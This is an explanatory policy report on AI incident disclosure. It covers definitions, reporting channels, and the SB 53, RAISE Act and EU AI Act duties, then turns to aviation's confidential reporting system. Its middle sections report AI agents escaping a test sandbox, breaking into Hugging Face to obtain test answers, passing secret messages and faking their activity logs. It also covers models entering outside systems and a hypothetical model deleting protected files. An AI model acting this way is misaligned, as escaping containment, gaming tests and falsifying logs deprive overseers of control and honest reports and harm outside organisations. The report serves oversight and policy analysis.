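# How governments and AI developers disclose and correct AI safety incidents

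## What an incident report is and what it must preserve

An AI incident report is a written account of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or acted outside the limits its operators had set. Companies that build AI systems write these reports, as do government agencies that test or use the systems. Incident reporting is much older in other fields. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes reports of aircraft incidents, and two health agencies jointly collect reports of what happened to people after vaccination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the design of any reporting system to four choices: which events are reported, what the reports must include, who must or may report, and who receives the information.

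Tests reveal many AI safety problems. Before releasing a model, and often afterwards, its developer puts it in situations meant to elicit dangerous behaviour, and sometimes the behaviour appears. Usually nobody is hurt, but the organisation that ran the test must still decide whether to tell anyone, how soon, in how much detail, and what to do if its first statement turns out to be wrong.

### Terms

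- An *AI safety incident* is an event, in testing or in use, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is an example from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual of a public archive of AI failures.
- A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In another of their examples, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power.
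- A *test result* is what a system did under conditions that testers arranged. Suppose that in a mock office, with invented staff and invented files, a model deletes documents it had orders to leave alone.
- *Disclosure* means telling people outside the organisation. It is *self-disclosure* if the developer announces the deleted documents before anyone else does.
- A *correction* is a dated change to a published statement that gives both the error and its replacement. A changelog of 11 June 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models replaces "max effort" with "high effort" as the setting at which one of them did best on a benchmark.
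- A *walk-back* is a later statement that an earlier one was mistaken or misunderstood, often with no evidence attached. In 2023 a US Air Force officer who had described a simulated drone attacking its operator said that he had misspoken.
- *Withholding* means openly declining to publish a result, for a stated reason. An agency announces that it has tested a model on questions about weapons and that the answers will stay classified.
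- *Concealment* means keeping a result from people entitled to it without telling them it exists. The developer of the office model leaves the deletions out of a file that its regulator asked for.

### How unsettled the definitions are

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the definitions of "AI incident" now in use disagree on whether harm must have happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024. It counts an event as an incident only if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "hazard" for danger that has not turned into harm. The AI Incident Database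 includes both alleged harm and near harm. Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also counts potential harm but requires that the event "becomes public", which excludes failures that are kept secret. Laws in Europe, California and New York use narrower categories.

People tend not to collect reports of events that a definition leaves out. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested ten incidents against a set of criteria for deciding which ones need attention across borders. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The exposure had done modest harm, rated 2 to 3 on a scale that runs up to 5, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. The criterion for near misses caught it, whereas a definition based only on harm done would have left it among the minor events. *Designing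 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven design choices, along with others such as who submits reports and whether they may stay anonymous. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

How to count incidents is also unsettled. If the office model deletes documents in 40 runs out of 100, that could be one incident or 40. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to count a single model's failure when it is spread over many people or many separate deployments. The AI Incident Database records a distinct event as a "variant" of an earlier one if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. It adds later news stories or lawsuits about the first event to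 the existing entry. This approach is sensible, but an archive with a different rule would get a different total from the same events.

Safety and security reports also call for different information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes security reporting as built around an attacker, a victim and a weakness that someone can patch, whereas safety reporting is about protecting outsiders from the AI system itself. An agent that breaks into another company's server is both the attacker and the product that went wrong, so a form designed for only one kind of report will miss part of what happened.

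### Where a report can go

The channel an organisation chooses settles who reads the report and who can alter it later.

A press statement reaches the widest audience but commits the organisation that issues it to very little compared with other kinds of report. Journalists read it first, and most of the public learns about it from their stories. The organisation can edit or remove the statement on its own website at any time, but it cannot change the copies in news stories.

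A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Researchers, customers, officials and reporters read it, and the developer controls the text. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later, with a dated changelog at the front. Most of the changes were small, such as correcting a wrong model name on some figures and using American spelling throughout. But the company had also changed a set of safeguards that limited the model's help with building frontier AI systems, and it rewrote the passages that described them. The programmer Simon Willison had quoted one of the original passages the day before the revision, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), and called it one of the more eyebrow-raising details in a 319-page document. Readers can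 learn from the changelog that the passages changed, and can see the original wording of one of them in Willison's post.

A confidential report to a regulator has far fewer readers. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, developers report certain grave events to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office or the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets, public safety and security. A developer that learns more later "may file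 an amended report" but doesn't have to, and the section doesn't specify what happens to the first version. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governments, treats having a reporting channel and publishing official records about specific incidents as separate criteria, so a government can meet the first without meeting the second.

A report to a legislature is usually more public and harder to change. From 1 January 2027 the same California office must send lawmakers a yearly anonymised and aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed; State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists due dates up to 2038. Lawmakers will be able to see patterns, but probably not who did what. At federal level, the Government Publishing Office's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* explains that agencies must give it any report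 Congress has required by statute, for posting online, between 30 and 60 days after submitting the report to Congress. Under the rules in GovInfo's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the agency's head may then change or remove the report only after consulting the committees that were due to receive it, and only if Congress enacts a joint resolution to allow it, except for technical changes and reports posted in error. A wider exception, which may well matter more than the rule for a military test, means that classified and other legally exempt material need never appear online.

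Anyone can read a public incident database, and outside editors control the entries. The AI Incident Database stores source documents, such as news stories, court filings and company disclosures, with a short summary of each event. Editors are supposed to preserve the wording of the sources, but they write the summaries themselves and may revise them. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to correct errors openly and to leave a note if they change what an incident covers. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify the entry or remove it from the incident collection. They record what sources allege without ruling on whether it is true, so an entry shows only that somebody made a documented claim.

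### Credibility and the record

An organisation that reports bad news needs to protect both its credibility and the record. Its credibility is how far an audience will believe what it says next. The record is the lasting, findable account of what happened, including any versions later replaced.

An incident report is useful to others only if it preserves the evidence behind its conclusions. Sidhu and colleagues want enough of the inputs, outputs, model version, settings and safeguards for an independent person to reconstruct the sequence of events, in logs that show any tampering. The version matters because a product can change a great deal under the same brand name. The report must also preserve the order in which people learned things. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight, the habit of treating a risk as obvious from the start because a later finding made it so. Editors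 can avoid this only if they have an account of what was known at each stage, which is lost when an organisation overwrites its first statement with its last one.

The same conduct often protects credibility and preserves the record, but it can do the first without the second. A company might post a test result, come to regret it and remove the page without comment. If few people noticed, its reputation survives. But an engineer elsewhere who meets the behaviour described in that result a year later has nothing to compare it with, and someone who half remembers the page cannot tell whether the company removed it because it was wrong or because it was awkward.

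In the opposite case, a company publishes everything it knows within two days, including a likely cause and a count of the systems affected, and finds within the month that both were wrong. The report is still valuable to investigators because it records what the people closest to the event believed at the time, but the public sees a company that got its facts wrong. The communications department will conclude that it should wait next time, and during that wait logs expire and people forget what happened.

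Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that would ease this second conflict. Each report is labelled initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body gives the series a single number to link the versions. For each date, and for the number of people affected, the reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The form separates the description of what the system did from any guess at the cause. A reporter who later changes an entry marked "estimated" is updating the account rather than contradicting it. This seems right, but Sidhu and colleagues offer the form as a starting point and report no trial of it. It also assumes that a patient official will read the reports, whereas a newspaper reader may see only that the number of people affected went up.

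### Why test results are harder to report than accidents

After an accident, someone outside the organisation usually knows about it, such as a passenger who complains, a hospital that keeps notes or a lawyer who files a suit. Outsiders detect a large share of incidents even where there is automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Incidents can still go unreported when outsiders know about them. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, where there is a patient who could speak up. When an incident occurs in a company's internal test, there is no victim to report it if the staff who ran the test say nothing.

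The organisation also holds all the evidence, including the instructions given to the model, the logs, the exact version and the runs in which nothing happened. For an accident, the AI Incident Database's preferred sources are a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company's own disclosure. For an internal test, the company's disclosure is likely to be the only one of these that exists. An outsider with access to the released model can try to repeat the result, but the company may have tested an earlier version, or one without the safeguards it added later.

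A test of this kind is partly staged, and it shows that a model did a certain thing under invented conditions in a certain share of runs. When people retell the finding, they drop the conditions first. "In a mock office, a model deleted protected documents in 40 runs out of 100" becomes "an AI deleted a company's documents", and the developer that was candid about its test now has to deny an event that never happened. A careful report therefore has to state what was real and what the testers made up, including whether anyone ran the test or only imagined it. People can also mistake a real event for part of a test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

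Most systems for recording AI failures leave out tests. Sidhu and colleagues limit their discussion of monitoring to systems already in use. The AI Incident Database classes a study in which altered street signs fooled image-recognition software as an "issue", not an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Its editors by default exclude errors that stay inside testing, and they count a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a model tries to escape from a sealed test environment and a built-in safeguard stops it, there is usually nothing to enter. These rules are reasonable for an archive of harm, but Gomez and colleagues observe that the reporting laws in Europe and California also apply, in most cases, only after harm has occurred. A company with a worrying test result is left with the press statement and the system card, and in both the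 organisation that ran the test writes the account of it and can change that account later.

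## Deciding whether a result must be reported, to whom and by when

A developer with a worrying test result first needs to know whether the law requires it to tell the government. In the United States, that depends mostly on state law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting laws for developers of the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and officials have already had to apply it to a well-known case.

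### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law calls such a company a "frontier developer", whether or not it has released the model. A company whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The full text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

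- *Stolen or altered weights.* Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- *Catastrophic harm.* Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- *Loss of control.* The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
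- *Deceiving the developer.* A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

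Most bad test results fall well short of these definitions. When the model deleted protected documents in the mock office, nobody was hurt, nobody touched the weights, and the files were invented. If the model had also falsified its logs to hide the deletions, the deception clause might apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The clause would not apply if the testers had built the office to test whether the model would hide things from them.

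### Deadlines, amendments and penalties

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is of limited use because it applies only to an event that already meets one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, so a developer that expects its model to injure someone may not yet have a duty under this clause.

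It is also unclear when the 15 days begin. The statute counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean the day an engineer notices something odd or the day lawyers conclude that it qualifies. Those days are likely to be close together after an accident, but they may be weeks apart after a test that leaves very many logs to read.

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that names the wrong cause in its first report therefore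 probably doesn't have to correct it, if the mistake was honest and reasonable.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no civil penalty under that section if it fails to. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly records amendments to the draft law that limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

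From 2027, the office must send lawmakers a yearly anonymised summary that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models of this size, so readers could often guess from even a short description which company was behind an incident. The office might therefore publish little more than totals.

### Test results that belong in other documents

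Developers may have to report a result even if it is not an incident. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries sent to the Office, like incident reports, are exempt from the state's public-records law.

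Whether a bad result must be reported can depend on why the company ran the test. A result from an assessment of catastrophic risk can end up in a required document, but there may be no such document for the same behaviour noticed by chance during routine product testing.

A large developer must also publish and comply with a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Through its framework, a company can bind itself to more than the statute requires. Whether companies keep these promises is disputed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including on loss of control, that it had committed to publish.

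### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline. Large developers must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and developers do not have to report to New York under it before then.

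The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered more near misses. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul and legislators later agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's wording.

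The European Union imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. The provider must tell a national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later, which suits an ongoing investigation better than California's optional amendment. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

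The second duty matters more to the large AI laboratories. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code comes closer than any other rules in force to the series of initial, follow-up and final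 reports that Sidhu and colleagues recommend.

Even so, the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to certain listed harms. The mock-office test caused none of these harms, so it would not have to be reported under the Act either.

### Two proposals for the US military

None of these laws was written for military testing. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer whose model misbehaves in a Pentagon trial may therefore not have to report it to California. Two proposals in Congress would create a reporting duty or channel inside the Defense Department.

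A House subcommittee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, released on 27 May 2026, would have the Secretary of Defense name an official to run a programme that comprehensively monitors AI incidents. No federal programme does this at present, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein. A "covered AI incident" would include an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably cause it, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A separate category covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit or systemic problems that could affect a mission or create a safety risk. Incidents and vulnerabilities can both arise in development and testing as well as in operation.

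This definition is far wider than California's. If a model deleted protected files in a military trial, the incident would probably qualify because the model had acted outside its guardrails, even if nobody was injured. Reports would not have to come from the company, since members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could also make protected disclosures. The draft does not make clear who, if anyone, would be required to report.

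A person who reports in good faith would not be subject to adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so the department could still act on the same facts if it learned them some other way, or punish the conduct behind the report. Wiley Rein, a law firm that would be writing for clients who sell to the Pentagon, notes that this is less security than contractors may hope for. It also suggests that they may become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models, which are often the most informative.

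The second proposal, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes three timetables. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, counted from the day it discovers that the issue is material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that everything it had told the department was still accurate and complete.

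The information that companies would have to share includes past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", which are the kind of behavior that tests find. The seven-day limit has a weakness because the company decides when an issue has become material, and therefore when the seven days begin. The 90-day certification partly offsets this, since an executive who must repeatedly sign a statement that the file is complete has a reason to ask what the test team has recently found. The certification would also force the company to revisit an earlier report, which California's optional amendment does not.

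### The duties side by side

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
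| RAISE Act (New York) | Incidents defined much as in California | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
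| General-purpose AI duty and Code of Practice (EU) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| House defence bill, May 2026 draft | Actual or foreseeable unintended harm; operating outside guardrails; materially degraded performance | Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors may report, to a Defense Department programme | None announced | Proposal |
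| Banks–Gillibrand bill | National security incidents; material vulnerabilities; worrying model behaviour | Contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more, to the Defense Department | 72 hours or 7 days; certification at least every 90 days | Proposal |

### The Hugging Face break-in, clause by clause

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, describes thousands of separate actions over several days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local,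 a San Francisco news site. The statute's text suggests that he was clearly right on two of the four clauses and probably right on a third, but the deception clause is open to argument.

The weights clause does not apply because nobody was hurt, and it still would not have applied if the agents had copied out all the weights of OpenAI's best model. California's legislature used a broader definition in the same law's whistleblower chapter, which protects staff who report dangers. That definition also covers stolen weights when the result is damage to property.

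The conduct fits the statute's provision on catastrophic harm well, since this was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had escaped the environment their developer had put them in. But the harm seems too small. John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, said at the hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Nobody has suggested a loss anywhere near $1 billion. It is hard to see how a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage has materialised if neither has happened, though a lawyer might point out that the statute attaches the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to the *risk*, and requires only that some "harm" result when the risk materialises.

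The loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury, though it otherwise seems the closest fit for this event. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and Lindsay declined to give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the company was still investigating. He said the answer would depend on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. The answer does not affect the duty to report this incident. If the same break-in had disabled software at a clinic and injured one patient, the clause might well have applied.

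Only the deception clause can apply without any injury or damage. Mission Local reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for evading a developer's monitoring. The secret messages are weaker evidence, since agents might pass notes only to do better on the test.

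The law's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is most naturally read as deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a public radio station's report from July, describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. If a model fakes its logs during a hacking test, it has done something the testers did not ask for, and the exception should not apply.

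The remaining part, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to settle. One could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company, while some of the records were false, demonstrates such an increase about as well as anything short of a disaster could. OpenAI could answer that the conditions were unusual. Lindsay told the hearing that the incident required an improvised communication channel, an unusually persistent internal model and reduced safeguards all at once, and that normal releases are not like this. The law does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, or who decides whether it occurred. In practice the developer judges first, since it holds the logs and chooses whether to file.

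Timing may also have affected the state's view. Snow testified on 10 August, and METR's findings, the best public evidence that the deception clause applied, came out late that month. The office may have known more than the public did when he spoke. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That fairly describes the law's purpose, but it does not explain why the faked logs did not qualify.

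The European code is a closer match because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring an injury. It is less certain whether the EU duty covered a test that partly involved an unreleased research model. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, a company with large enough Pentagon contracts would probably have had to report the behaviour within seven days of deciding it was material.

### Near misses that fall outside

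Other events from 2026 show what the California definition leaves out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru, a policy manager there, told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. A test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the targets' names closely resembled the invented ones in the test. Nobody was injured, and Guru did not describe any attempt to deceive Anthropic. One of the models was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with such models, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report that case even if someone had been injured.

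KQED reported that OpenAI separately disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its sealed environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Mission Local also describes unauthorised access by Meta's systems and the hijacking of a German website, which Reuters linked to OpenAI agents. It reports that SB 53 did not cover those events either.

Some gaps in the reporting rules are unrelated to the size of the damage. If a model tries to escape and a barrier stops it, nobody has been injured, and no clause covers the attempt unless the model also deceived its developer. A lie told in a test of whether the model will lie falls under the exception, however skilful or alarming the lie is. A developer that catches a thief halfway through copying its weights need not tell the Office of Emergency Services. The EU's definition of a serious incident would also exclude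 most of these cases, because it requires harm. Governments are not close to filling these gaps. Qiao and colleagues graded 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What the state has received

California does not have to publish any figures on filings until its first yearly summary, due from January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, so the evidence until then is indirect. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She may have meant the law as a whole, including its frameworks and quarterly summaries. A lack of reports would not prove that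 companies were breaking the incident rule, because the definitions are so narrow that every company might comply fully and still file nothing for years.

Information about the Hugging Face case reached the state by other routes. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that the Attorney General had then opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details of its models' security. A subpoena can get far more information from a company than a short incident form can, but an official must first know that something has happened. In this case, the state knew at least partly because the two companies had gone public.

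### Whether to widen the duty

The law's preamble offers a good argument for widening the definition of a reportable incident. The legislature wrote that timely reports would let the government respond when capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A definition that mostly requires an injury cannot produce reports early enough for that. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They expect incidents like the summer's to become more frequent and more serious.

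Anthropic's search of its logs is probably the best practical argument for a wider duty to file reports. Three break-ins had gone unnoticed, or at least unreported, until another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. A confidential report to the state would have prompted the same search only if the state had passed the lesson on, so a wider duty would also need a way to warn other developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

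Some of the companies now agree that the law needs changes. In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Guru raised the possibility of lowering the computing threshold, since less capable models had also done dangerous things.

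One argument against a broad reporting duty is that it could produce too many reports. Developers run dangerous-capability tests to see dangerous behaviour, and if they had to report every instance, a small state office could receive thousands of reports about models doing what testers had asked of them. Singer and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices that California has to get right early. Companies might also test less so that they have less to report, or phrase their findings to stay below the reporting threshold. Reports about near misses could contain instructions for repeating them. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, argues that regulation belongs at federal level, and companies would find one definition easier to follow than four. But Congress has not passed a general AI law, so for now, leaving regulation to it would mean waiting.

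These objections are strong against reporting every bad test result but much weaker against reporting events that the testers did not arrange. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, someone steals a frontier model's weights, or a model defeats a control that was not being tested. It would cover the Hugging Face case and, if it applied to all of a developer's models, Anthropic's three cases, but not the mock office. It would still miss attempts that a barrier stopped, which might be better reported through a voluntary channel.

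Since the summer, California has acted on other parts of the problem. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), but neither changes what counts as an incident. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). His office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

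## Getting staff and contractors to report what they saw

Reporting rules work only if the company knows what happened. When a model escapes during an internal test, the only person who knows may be the engineer who set up the test or the contractor who read the logs, and that person may have made the mistake that let it out. Aviation regulators have spent fifty years trying to get people in this position to speak up.

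### How confidential reporting works in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had had a similar incident in October but had shared the lesson only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The following spring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme, and it then asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that people would report more freely if a third party kept them anonymous.

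NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form. An identification strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
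3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for one in use.
4. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter with questions. They combine several people's accounts of the same event into one record.
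5. NASA returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter without keeping a copy, removes identifying details from the text and destroys the original.
6. The edited record goes into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints excerpts from the most instructive reports.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. It cannot order repairs, so it relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to act on its warnings.

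The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of the same violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his or her licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Finally, the pilot must have sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it, and must prove this with the returned strip, which only the pilot has.

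This design limits what people can learn from the reports. Once NASA has destroyed the original, nobody can go back to it with a new question. The number of reports is also a poor guide to how often something happens, since people choose whether to file. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on that number. NASA (2017) describes the system as neither a whistleblowing channel nor a means of enforcement, and a passenger could not use it to find out which airline is careless.

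### Just culture and compulsory reporting

The FAA's conditions follow the principle of *just culture*, under which an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest errors that people report. The idea grew out of dissatisfaction with the "no-blame culture" of the 1990s. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason objected that no-blame policies failed to confront people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, took dangerous risks. He estimated that only about 10 per cent of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable. This was a general impression from a few aviation organisations, but if it is roughly right, most people have little to fear from a fair system.

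Agreeing on where honest error ends is harder. New Zealand's aviation regulator chose to act only against recklessness, not ordinary negligence. But the country's aviation statute still made carelessness an offence at the time, and the regulator believed this was why many people hesitated to report.

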